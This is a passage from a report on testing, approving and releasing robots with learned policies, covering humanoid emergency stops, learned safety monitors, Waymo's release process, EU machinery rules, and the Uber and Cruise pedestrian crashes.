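If one situation in 20 makes both the policy and the protective layer fail, the bound is about 2 per 10 million robot-hours, six times what it would be if their failures were fully independent. Making the layer ten times more reliable in the other situations would barely lower the bound, so the manufacturer should spend its money on finding the shared causes of failure.

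Shared causes matter even more when the target is strict. To protect toddlers, the controlled descent must fail in no more than one of 2,200 falls. If one fall in 20 began with a child clinging to the leg, and the descent failed in those falls, its failure rate would be 110 times the limit even if it worked in all the others.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

For a machine bolted to the floor, a protective layer can be as simple as a switch that cuts the power. Mantis Robotics (2026) says its MR-1 arm, which can move at up to 10 metres per second, has a safety certificate for work without a fence, with safety functions at PL d. Once the arm has stopped, it stays where it is, but a walking robot falls over if it loses power.

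Ding, Cui and two other Siemens engineers (2026) explain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that machinery standards assume a machine without power is safe. The safe state of a walking robot, however, is to stand still and keep balancing, which takes power and working software. They call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap" and studied a Unitree G1 humanoid to find exactly which part of an emergency stop it affects.

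Their robot carried a one-inch cube between two workstations in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor closed off most of the edge, and a light curtain covered the open side, so anyone who broke its beams triggered a stop. The light curtain and an emergency-stop button were connected to a safety-rated controller, which sent the stop command to the robot over a wireless safety protocol. Software on the robot then signalled the balancing controller to come to a standing halt. The robot could not start again until an operator reset the system.

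Ding and colleagues compared this arrangement with a published Siemens example of an emergency stop for ordinary machinery, in which two contactors (heavy-duty electrical switches) cut the power.

| Part of the stop | Dangerous failures per billion hours in the reference example | On the G1 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the need to stop | 0.9 | Not yet calculated, but standard methods apply |
| Deciding to stop | 5.0 | Not yet calculated, but standard methods apply |
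| Carrying out the stop | 1.45 | No known rate |
| Total | 7.35 | No known rate |

The reference total easily meets PL e. Over the household fleet's 5 million robot-hours a year, it would mean one dangerous failure about every 27 years. But the total depends on the contactors, which the G1 doesn't have. It has a wireless link, an onboard computer with no safety rating, and Unitree's proprietary balancing controller instead. Nobody can therefore calculate a failure rate for the whole stop, however good the light curtain is.

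To test what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller, the engineers switched off the wireless access point, disconnected the antenna, unplugged the wired link and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds, an improvement on the early Digit that fell when it lost communication.

Twelve trials without a fall still allow a fall rate of up to 22% per stop, which is too high for any SIL. The manufacturer of a similar robot would need about 3,000 trials without a fall to support even the loosest limit for SIL 3. All four methods also test much the same event, a robot that no longer receives messages. They don't test a crash of the robot's own computer or a fault in its balancing controller, so the risk from those failures remains unknown.

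A walking robot also cannot stop at once. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down before it can stand still, and braking too hard can make it fall. On the G1, this part of the stop took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds.

Ding and colleagues give a worst-case time of about 1.1 seconds from when the beam is broken to when the robot stops, which seems to include the measured wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds. With the 192 milliseconds that the system allows before it treats the link as lost, the total is closer to 1.3 seconds. At the standard's walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a person would cover about 1.8 to 2 metres in that time, and the robot might be walking towards them. A factory can place a light curtain that far from the robot, but a family kitchen rarely has the space.

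The study covers one robot doing one simple task, and leaves stopping distances and false alarms for later work. In the meantime, it suggests limiting how often the robot has to stop, keeping its walking speed low enough for it to recover, and treating faults in the balancing controller as fall hazards that need physical protection. For a household robot, this again means padding, low speed and keeping the toddler away.

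### How Digit stops

Agility's third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, and later an onboard one that can intervene if the main software makes a bad decision. It also added a Category 1 stop, in which the robot comes to a controlled halt before its power goes off. (A Category 0 stop cuts the power immediately.)

Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that the onboard controller provides safety functions at PL d. That rating is useful evidence about the controller, but it does not measure the chance that Digit falls during a safety stop.

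Digit 5 responds to nearby people in stages. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, the separate safety controller can make the robot move around a person, stop or sit down if someone gets too close. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* adds that the robot can sit by switching off its motors.

Sitting down is a clever way to address the fail-passive gap, because a seated robot needs no power to stay where it is. The household robot's controlled descent relies on the same idea. But a robot that is already off balance may not reach the seated position. The founder of the German company Neura Robotics says that in this case its 80 kg humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it cannot, collapses onto itself (Mint, *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*). If this works reliably, it would keep the robot from falling across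 a room onto someone, though a child holding its leg would still be in danger.

### Warnings

Digit 5 also uses lights and sounds to show what it is about to do. These can help trained warehouse workers, who know what the signals mean and have room to step aside.

Warnings do much less against a fall. The household robot could hit a toddler's head within about 0.7 seconds, so an alarm that sounds as the robot starts to lean comes too late for many adults to react. A toddler may not understand the alarm, or may come closer to see what is making the noise. The manufacturer's calculation for toddlers should assume that warnings prevent no harm.

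### When the protective layer is itself learned

Unlike a light curtain, which reacts to anything that breaks its beams, Digit 5 has to recognise people, and it uses AI to do so. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that Agility's technology chief would not say exactly which sensors the system uses, only that there are several vision-based types. A customer would need to know how often the system misses people, especially those who are crouching or partly hidden.

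In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to predict whether a G1 humanoid could still stop safely as it picked up an object, carried it across a room and put it down. They recorded the robot's state at many moments, simulated an emergency stop from each one, and labelled the state unsafe if the stop ended in a fall or collision. The monitor learned to predict these labels so that it could trigger a stop before the robot reached an unsafe state.

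On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor identified 94.1% of the unsafe states and correctly passed 70.0% of the safe ones. The 5.9% miss rate is within the range for SIL 1. In simulation, changing the monitor's threshold could make it more cautious.

| Threshold | Unsafe states identified | Safe states passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| 0.53 | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| 0.57 | 81.5% | 98.9% |

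Sun and colleagues argue that identifying more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2. That percentage is in the SIL 2 range, but it comes from a simulator, at a setting that wrongly flags 38% of safe states. In another simulated test, raising the friction of the floor made the robot's feet stick and the robot trip, which cut the share of unsafe states identified from 88.8% to 74.7%. The resulting miss rate of about 25% is too high for any SIL. A SIL also requires a rigorous development process, and it has to cover the stop as well as the prediction. Most of the unsafe cases were collisions of the upper body during the stop, so the results are weaker evidence about falls.

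Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on falls in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*. They trained a policy to stop a G1 from almost any movement, plus two models that estimate whether the stop will succeed. The robot attempts an upright stop only if both estimates are good for five control steps in a row (0.1 seconds). Otherwise its joints switch to damping, which resists movement but lets the robot fall.

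In simulation, the policy stopped the robot in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts from unfamiliar poses. Success was above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second and fell between 2 and 3, which is another reason to keep a household robot slow. The two models wrongly approved 3.9% of the stops that failed in familiar conditions (31 of 797) and 18.5% of those that failed on unfamiliar movements.

Long and colleagues also ran 150 trials on a real G1. The robot failed the hardest of the five movements in 28 of 30 trials, as the models had predicted, but it also failed the easiest in three of 30. These trials are weak evidence of the models' accuracy because the researchers had not recorded the robot's pose and inferred each fall from the output of the same models they were testing.

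If the robot cannot avoid falling, another learned policy could control how it falls. *SafeFall* (2025) trained one that cut peak contact forces by 68.3%. However, that policy is meant to protect the robot's expensive parts, and a fall that does them less damage may still injure a child underneath the robot.

The chip company NVIDIA sells Halos for Robotics, a platform for learned safety functions that Agility is using in Digit 5. NVIDIA says that the platform's safety processor is "SIL 3 capable" and has its own power and clocks, separate from the computer that runs the AI. It also says that a monitor detects when camera images are unlike the training data, for example because a light has gone out, and that the system then falls back to a safer state. Even if these claims are correct, the SIL 3 figure applies to the hardware that acts on a detection and does not limit how often the AI fails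 to detect a person in a clear, well-lit image.

In one of NVIDIA's examples, an autonomous forklift keeps stopping inside a trailer because its sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. To prevent these stops, an AI system uses warehouse cameras to check the loading area for people, and mutes the forklift's own safety functions if it finds nobody. NVIDIA says this improves both productivity and safety, and that the testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept.

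The productivity gain is easy to believe, but the effect on safety depends on the camera system. Suppose the cameras and the forklift's sensors each miss one person in 100, independently. If either can stop the forklift, both miss a person once in 10,000 cases. If the cameras can mute the forklift's sensors, one miss by the cameras removes both layers, and the rate rises to one in 100.

A learned layer is much easier to justify if it can add protection but never remove it. Agility is using NVIDIA's accredited inspection lab to check the safety software and AI in its Digit robot before an outside body certifies the robot. That body should ask which of the AI's outputs can switch off or delay another protection.

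Running the same AI model on two computers protects against a hardware fault or a software crash, but not against the model's own errors. If the model misses a baby under a blanket, both computers will miss the baby. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts person detection on two computers, so that one keeps working if the other fails, and aims for PL d. The paper acknowledges that AI perception gives probabilities while safety standards expect predictable behaviour.

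Moving the learning into a separate layer still helps, because the manufacturer can test a person detector on thousands of staged encounters, with dummies in place of children. Under the 3/n rule, it would need 3,000 encounters without a miss to support a miss rate of at most one in 1,000. Those encounters would have to include babies on the floor, costumes and poor light in realistic proportions, and the manufacturer would have to repeat the test after retraining the detector.

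The manufacturer could also avoid the need for recognition by using a simple distance sensor that stops the robot for anything within reach, whether it is a child or a chair. However, stopping can make a walking robot fall. If the sensor caused one needless stop every 10 robot-hours, and one stop in 10,000 ended in a fall, the stops would add one fall per 100,000 robot-hours and double the rate assumed so far. To show that stopping is at least that safe, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 stops without a fall, or 300 for each test robot.

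## Approving, limiting or refusing the release

The manufacturer has the results of its test year, estimates for its worst hazards and a plan for 6,600 deliberate falls. Someone in the company still has to decide whether 5,000 families get a robot.

The company should decide what counts as good enough before it sees the results. Published limits on deaths differ by a factor of up to 300, so a company that picks its limit afterwards can usually find one that its robot meets. In Waymo's 2023 safety-case paper, Favarò and colleagues distinguish the acceptance criterion from the validation target, a value that developers use to argue that they have met the criterion. For the household robot, the criterion might be at most one severe event per billion robot-hours in homes with toddlers. One validation target would then be 6,600 deliberate falls in which the controlled descent never fails.

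The plan also has to cover the case where the descent fails once in the 6,600 falls. Reaching the same 95% confidence then requires about 10,400 falls in total, with no second failure. A descent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the original test, but extending the test after one failure raises that chance to nearly 8%. To keep it at 5%, the company has to allow for the extension from the start.

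Once the evidence is in, the company has four options.

| Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|
| The robot meets the criterion under all the planned conditions | Full release |
| It meets the criterion only under narrower conditions | Limited release under those conditions |
| It does not meet the criterion yet, but a feasible test or design change could settle the matter | Delay |
| Its risk is above the limit, or no feasible evidence could show otherwise | Refusal of this version |

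The manufacturer can make different decisions about different uses of the same robot. It might delay sales to families with toddlers until it has finished the deliberate-fall tests. It might also refuse to let this version handle knives at all, because it has no way to show that the policy will never hand one to a child.

The decision record should name the person who accepted the remaining risk, so that nobody can later claim the decision was someone else's. It should also list the version, the conditions, the assumptions behind the estimates and any staff objections. If a toddler is later hurt, investigators can check which assumption was wrong.

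### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has probably published the most detailed account of such a process for a learned robot. Its safety staff assess each new version against twelve criteria.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Possible causes of each hazard, against a risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and what harm could follow |
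| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the test attached to each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance | How the car handles conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars, especially near fast roads |
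| Rules of the road | How well the car obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations with a high potential for injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, by the worst harm that could plausibly follow |
| Risk management | Remaining gaps between intended and actual behaviour, each with a deadline |
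| Field safety | Whether staff can spot new risks in service and act on them |

Some of these criteria concern the work of checking the car more than the car itself. In verification, for example, Waymo checks how much of the planned testing is complete and tracks any failed requirement whose risk is above "very low".

Favarò and colleagues describe three tiers of responsibility at Waymo. Each method of assessment has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the version under review. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then makes the decision and is accountable for it. The board also approves the targets before each round of evaluation, so the people who run the tests don't have the final say on the targets. Waymo usually treats results from a new criterion as background information at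 first and makes the criterion part of the formal review later.

At Waymo, a separate team led by certified safety experts who did not develop the methods writes the safety case and challenges its reasoning. Another internal reviewer checks for bias. This separation of roles is sensible, but everyone involved works for Waymo, so the process has no outside member who could block a release.

The board's approval comes with limits, which it can set in four ways:

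- It can leave out conditions in which it has less confidence, such as dense fog.
- It can introduce the new version gradually across the fleet, with extra monitoring.
- It can cap the total mileage.
- It can divide that mileage among cities, with less for places where the cars' performance is more uncertain.

The mileage cap is particularly relevant to severe events because it limits expected harm even when their rate is uncertain. The other controls can lower that rate by keeping the cars away from conditions they handle badly.

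Waymo's board combines the twelve results by judgement because Favarò and colleagues consider a fully quantitative total unachievable at present. No criterion formally outranks another, and they write that a single failing indicator seldom makes the risk unreasonable. But they add in a footnote that single events have blocked an entire deployment and restricted an active one. Waymo has not published a rule for when a single event should block or restrict a deployment.

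### Whether one hazard should veto a release

A written veto is possible. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, proposes a simulated test for robot arms that pick up and place objects, with five thresholds that a policy must all meet:

- It grasps the object in at least 92% of trials.
- Its average time per task is at most 1.1 times that of a baseline.
- It has no collisions.
- It drops the object in at most 3% of trials.
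- It misses its grasp at most 1.2 times as often as the baseline.

The test also gives each policy a score out of 100, in which good results can offset bad ones. Kim ran seven learned models and a conventional scripted controller through 68 scenarios. The controller completed every task and scored 76. All seven models failed every task, but one, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T, scored 49 because it moved quickly and hit nothing. A policy that collides loses only 25 points, so it could score up to 75, one point less than the controller. The five thresholds correctly reject all seven models, whatever their scores.

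The same thing could happen with the household robot. Suppose the manufacturer marks it out of 100 on ten equally weighted criteria, and it gets 95 on nine of them and zero on falls near toddlers. Its average is 85.5. Neater laundry would raise that average without making toddlers any safer. With a veto, the robot's benefits to some people can't offset the danger to others. A veto is also harder to manipulate under commercial pressure than a weighted score, since nobody can get the release approved by adjusting a weight.

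There are good arguments against vetoes too. A veto on any conceivable death would block every useful robot. Each added veto also raises the chance of refusing a good robot by mistake. If a manufacturer applies twelve vetoes, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good robot, it would refuse 46% of good robots. These refusals matter if the robot would prevent more harm than it causes, as a driverless taxi might.

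A rule of zero collisions can even reward a developer for testing less. A policy that collides in 1% of runs has about a 50% chance of getting through 68 scenarios without a collision, but only a 5% chance of getting through 300. The rule therefore also needs a minimum number of trials. (Kim's collisions are contacts between the arm and other objects, so they reveal little about injuries.)

A veto also gives engineers a reason to rate a hazard just below the level that triggers it, so someone who is not responsible for the launch date should assign the severity ratings.

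On balance, the household manufacturer should use vetoes for the few hazards that could kill or permanently injure someone, and trade off the rest. Each veto should set a limit on the hazard's rate, state how much evidence is needed to show that the robot meets it, and apply only where the hazard can arise. A robot that fails the toddler limit may still be acceptable in a home that toddlers never visit. Waymo's reliance on judgement is easier to defend because the company has hundreds of millions of driverless miles on record. A written rule is more necessary for a new company that has no record and has investors waiting.

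### A staged release

Instead of selling all 5,000 robots at once, the manufacturer could start with a few. Suppose it wants the expected number of severe events in the first stage to stay below 0.1, even if the true rate is as high as the test year allows. The stage can then last for

0.1 ÷ 3.4 per million ≈ 29,000 robot-hours,

or 29 robots for a year.

If no severe event occurs during the stage, the manufacturer will have a total of about 905,000 robot-hours without one, and the upper bound will fall only from 3.4 to 3.3 per million robot-hours. Even a robot whose true rate equalled the original bound would have a 90% chance of completing the stage without a severe event.

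Each clean stage would allow the next to be about 3% larger. At that pace, the manufacturer would need more than 100 consecutive clean stages to reach the 30 million robot-hours that support the EU's indicative figure for automated driving. A company that doubles its fleet after every quarter without a severe event is therefore expanding much faster than its evidence allows.

The stage also does not reduce the risk to each participant. With 29 robots instead of 5,000, fewer people are in danger, but at the bound each of them still has a yearly risk of about 1 in 880. To lower that risk, the manufacturer has to change the robot or the conditions, for example by adding an independent protective layer. The table uses the bounds calculated earlier for such a layer, on the same assumptions.

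| Protective layer | Upper bound per 100 million robot-hours | Largest first stage | Yearly risk per person at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340 | 29 robots for a year | 1 in 880 |
| Fails once in 100 dangerous situations, but one situation in 20 defeats both policy and layer | 20 | 490 robots for a year | 1 in 15,000 |
| Fails once in 100, independently of the policy | 3.4 | 2,900 robots for a year | 1 in 88,000 |

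Handling about 300 staged emergencies successfully could therefore justify a much larger first stage of the release than years of uneventful operation could, provided the manufacturer has also searched thoroughly for shared causes of failure. The risks in the last column are averages over everyone in the home, so a toddler's risk would be higher.

A small stage can still reveal common problems. At the rates assumed earlier, 29,000 robot-hours would produce about three bruises and 13 close calls. If the homes resemble the test sites, only about 3% of those close calls should be of a new kind, or 0.4 on average. The chance of three or more such close calls would be less than 1%, so seeing that many would be a strong sign that real homes differ from the test sites.

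The safest participants are healthy adult volunteers who live without children, but their homes provide the least evidence about risks to toddlers. Success there is therefore a poor reason to extend sales to families. The manufacturer needs the deliberate falls and tests with child dummies to justify that step.

### Stop rules

A staged release limits harm only if someone stops it when things go wrong. The manufacturer should write down beforehand what would trigger a halt, what each halt covers and who can order it. After an accident, managers will know what a halt would cost the company, which will give them a strong incentive to call the accident a freak event.

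Waymo's field-safety criterion includes partial or complete suspension of the service, but Favarò and colleagues give no numerical triggers for suspension. The household fleet could use the following rules.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Any severe event | Halt every robot that runs the same policy |
| A fall within reach of a child | Halt the robots in homes with children until engineers know the cause |
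| 65 or more close calls in the fleet in one week | Stop deliveries, and undo the latest update if the rise followed it |
| Three new kinds of close call during the first stage | Do not expand, and repeat the hazard search |
| A robot sends no safety data for two days | Switch that robot off remotely once it is seated |

The threshold of 65 is a compromise between false alarms and missed alarms. The full fleet should have about 44 close calls a week. If nothing has changed, chance would produce 65 or more in a week about once in 11 years. If the underlying rate doubled, the fleet would have a more than 99% probability of reaching the threshold in the first week. A stage of 29 robots has only about one close call a month, so a doubling there could go unnoticed for a long time.

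Close calls and deaths may have different causes, so a week with few close calls is poor evidence of safety. A sudden rise in close calls is still a good reason to pause deliveries and investigate. The robots should log close calls automatically, because staff may hesitate to file a report if they know it will halt deliveries.

A single death is a lot of data about a machine that is supposed to be very safe, though some managers will object that it is too little to justify halting 5,000 robots. The engineers in the earlier example gave a 90% chance to a rate of one severe event per billion robot-hours and a 10% chance to one per million. The chance of at least one severe event in the fleet's first year is 0.5% at the lower rate and over 99% at the higher rate. If one happens, the probability that the higher rate is correct rises from 10% to about 96%.

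Halting also creates problems. A robot has to sit down safely before it switches off, and an owner who depends on it to get out of bed needs a carer the same day. The manufacturer should arrange this help before the release, because otherwise it will hesitate to use the rule. It should also decide beforehand what evidence would allow a restart, and leave the decision to restart to the people who approve releases, not the team that wrote the fix.

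### Approving software updates

According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company repeats its review before it makes a safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or changes the vehicle. The household robot's manufacturer needs a similar rule.

If an update makes all earlier evidence worthless, a manufacturer that updates often has almost no usable evidence. The table shows the upper bound after the full fleet has used one version for that version's whole lifetime without a severe event.

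| New version | Fleet hours per version | Upper bound per million robot-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 96,000 | 31 |
| Every three months | 1.25 million | 2.4 |
| Every year | 5 million | 0.6 |

If the manufacturer releases a new version every week, a week without a severe event is still consistent with a rate as high as 3.1 severe events per 100,000 robot-hours, about nine times the bound from the original test year. The manufacturer is replacing the version by the time it has even this weak evidence.

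Discarding all data from earlier versions is usually too strict. An update that changes only the robot's voice should not affect its balance if the two systems are separate. Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo uses data from earlier versions that remain "behaviorally relevant", and that its confidence in the data depends on how much has changed. They do not explain how Waymo tests for relevance, which is the hard part when a company retrains a policy.

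The manufacturer can test this by feeding the new policy the sensor data recorded during the test year and comparing its movements with the old policy's. If the two match throughout, the new version would presumably also have gone the year without a severe harm, so the bound of 3.4 per million applies to it too. If they differ in 1% of the hours, the engineers can focus their testing on those 8,760 hours, in simulation or with real robots. The recordings must not be part of the new policy's training data, because a policy can match examples it was trained on and behave differently elsewhere.

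Replay works best for small changes, because once the new policy takes a different action, the recording no longer shows what the robot's cameras would have seen next. The comparison also covers only situations that occurred in the test year. If no child hung on the robot's arm that year, even a perfect match provides no direct evidence about how the new policy would respond to a child doing so.

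A company might instead point to its history of harmless updates. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, the next update after 52 harmless weekly ones would have a 98% chance of being harmless. At that rate, the company should still expect about one harmful update a year. The company may also have missed harmful updates in the past, since one that raised the rate of severe harms from one to ten per billion robot-hours would probably cause no accident before the next version replaced it.

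Evidence about separate protective measures carries over more easily to a new policy. For example, the results of the 6,600 deliberate falls still apply if the robot falls in the same ways under the new policy as under the old one. If it now tends to fall while carrying a laundry basket, the manufacturer has to repeat the tests with baskets.

Even a policy that has not changed may need new evidence when its surroundings change. In Kim's study, the fine-tuned GR00T model succeeded in 97.65% of trials on the benchmark Kim had trained it for, but failed all 68 tasks in the other simulator, which had different graphics, physics and objects. Moving from test flats to family homes may be a smaller change, but the manufacturer should check this rather than assume it.

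The manufacturer should also send each update to a few robots first. In an earlier example, a shared fault caused 50 severe events across the fleet within days. If only 100 of the 5,000 robots had received the faulty update by then, the expected number of severe events would have been one. The exception is an update that repairs a known danger, because a slow rollout leaves most families with the old fault. In that case the manufacturer can immediately restrict what the robots do and still test the repair properly.

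### Outside approvals

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, takes effect in January 2027. It excludes motor vehicles, which have a separate EU approval system, and household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment. The wording doesn't make clear whether a humanoid that does laundry is a household appliance, so the manufacturer should ask the authorities before relying on either reading.

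If the regulation does apply, the manufacturer may be able to approve most of the robot without an outside body. The manufacturer itself assesses any machine outside a list of higher-risk categories. Under the list, an outside body must assess systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. In a complete machine, the outside body assesses only those systems.

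The household robot's learned policy walks and folds towels, and a conventional controller performs the controlled descent. On a straightforward reading of the law, no outside body has to examine the policy, even though its mistakes cause the falls. If the manufacturer added a learned detector that stops the robot near children, that detector might need outside assessment. Legal requirements are therefore strictest for learned components in the protective layer. This makes some sense because people rely on that layer when everything else fails, but it leaves the manufacturer to judge how often the layer has to act.

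The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. A detector whose parameters never change after sale does not evolve in the ordinary sense, although training produced its behaviour. Intertek (2025), a testing company with a commercial interest in more testing, warns that the term covers much more than many technologists might assume. The warning is reasonable, and the manufacturer should establish whether the term covers its product before it finishes the design.

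Even when a manufacturer assesses its own machine, the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires the machine to be stable enough not to overturn or fall, and a loss of power or communication must not create a hazardous situation. Both requirements are difficult to meet for a robot that falls over when its motors switch off. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet a requirement fully, the manufacturer must come as close as possible. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and allow correction at all times. These requirements would help to prevent severe events, but the regulation sets no maximum rate for such events, so the manufacturer still needs its own acceptance criterion.

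The rules require the robot's control system to keep a log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload. If the robot has self-evolving behaviour, it must also keep data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems for a year. Authorities can request these records to check that the robot complies, and the manufacturer could use the same kinds of data for its stop rules.

The regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates or increases a risk serious enough to require certain new protective measures. A planned weekly update is not a substantial modification, however much it changes the way the robot walks. The manufacturer's own rule for approving updates therefore has to be stricter than this definition.

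The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, largely removed machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements for high-risk AI, which might have added a second set of checks. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that their effectiveness will depend on what the Commission writes.

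The amended AI Act also defines a safety component more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does. It includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety, even if protecting people is not its purpose. A learned policy that can topple a robot onto a toddler seems to fit, though whether it is legally high-risk depends on other conditions. If the Commission follows this definition closely, the policy could face AI-specific requirements from 2028. A manufacturer that launches in early 2027 may have sold its first 5,000 robots well before then.

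## Where release decisions failed on rare severe events

Uber, Cruise, Figure and Waymo have all faced a decision like the household manufacturer's. Uber's and Cruise's cars hit and severely harmed people, a former employee accuses Figure of dismissing a danger, and Waymo has repeatedly had to correct its cars after releasing them.

### Uber in Tempe

In March 2018 Uber was testing self-driving cars on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, with one employee in each driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The test counts as a release because the cars operated among the public. On the evening of 18 March, one of the cars, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing.

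According to the official US accident report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the woman it hit 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
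| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It could predict that someone would cross there only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and even then it did not assume that the person intended to cross.

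The NTSB considers classification errors normal in a system under development. Here they were so dangerous because of the rules that engineers had built around them, including the rule for emergencies. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in emergencies, so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when that second began.

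After the second had passed, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and even a person waiting for a signal needs a quarter of a second to react.

Hard braking could still have helped. If the car had braked at the software's limit of 0.71 times gravity for the whole 1.2 seconds, it would have hit her at roughly 18 miles an hour instead of 39, with about a fifth of the energy. (This ignores the time brakes take to build up force, and a separate limit in the software on how suddenly braking could increase.)

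Uber held off braking because it reasonably feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. In the previous year and a half, its cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say whether false alarms caused any of these. But a company that judges its braking rule by counting ordinary incidents will tend to favour fewer sudden stops, because the count is very unlikely to include a death that a sudden stop would have prevented.

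Uber had also removed two other layers of protection. One was the Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during self-driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated its system on 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. In a track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

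The other layer was a second employee in each car. Uber dropped that role in autumn 2017, about five months before the crash, which allowed it to put more test cars on the road.

That left one operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Her failure does not make Uber's decision sound, because people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures, and they get worse at it as the system gets better. Uber also had direct evidence of the problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it rarely checked the videos from its cars.

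Uber also knew about the danger of people crossing the road away from pedestrian crossings. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber trained the operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. But Uber had not designed the software to account for this hazard. It had no dedicated safety manager at the time, and its head of operations was also doing that job.

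A long record on the same route could not make up for this. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles. By the 3/n rule, driving that far without a death is consistent with a death rate of up to about 540 per 100 million miles, nearly 500 times the human average that RAND used.

The faults could be fixed. Uber kept the tracking history when a classification changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, ended the one-second delay, and worked with Volvo so that both braking systems could run together. In a simulation of the crash, its software from September 2018 detected the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time, though the engineers already knew which accident they had to prevent. Uber resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour and saw no increase in false alarms, but this doesn't establish how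 the new braking rule would have worked at 45 miles an hour.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a human hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the next few seconds from investigations that Cruise had commissioned. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off again to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour and stopped because its wheels were slipping. It still had not recognised that she was there. Without the wheel slip, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

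Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after many kinds of collision, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. After other kinds, the cars were supposed to stay still. The software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact, so the car pulled over. An outside engineering firm found no hardware or software failure, so this was the kind of danger that ISO 21448 covers. Staying still would have been safer in this case, but a walking robot can cause harm even by stopping.

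Cruise already had remote staff who could have checked the scene. They were connected to the car's cameras within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that the car would not have dragged the pedestrian if it had waited for their confirmation before moving.

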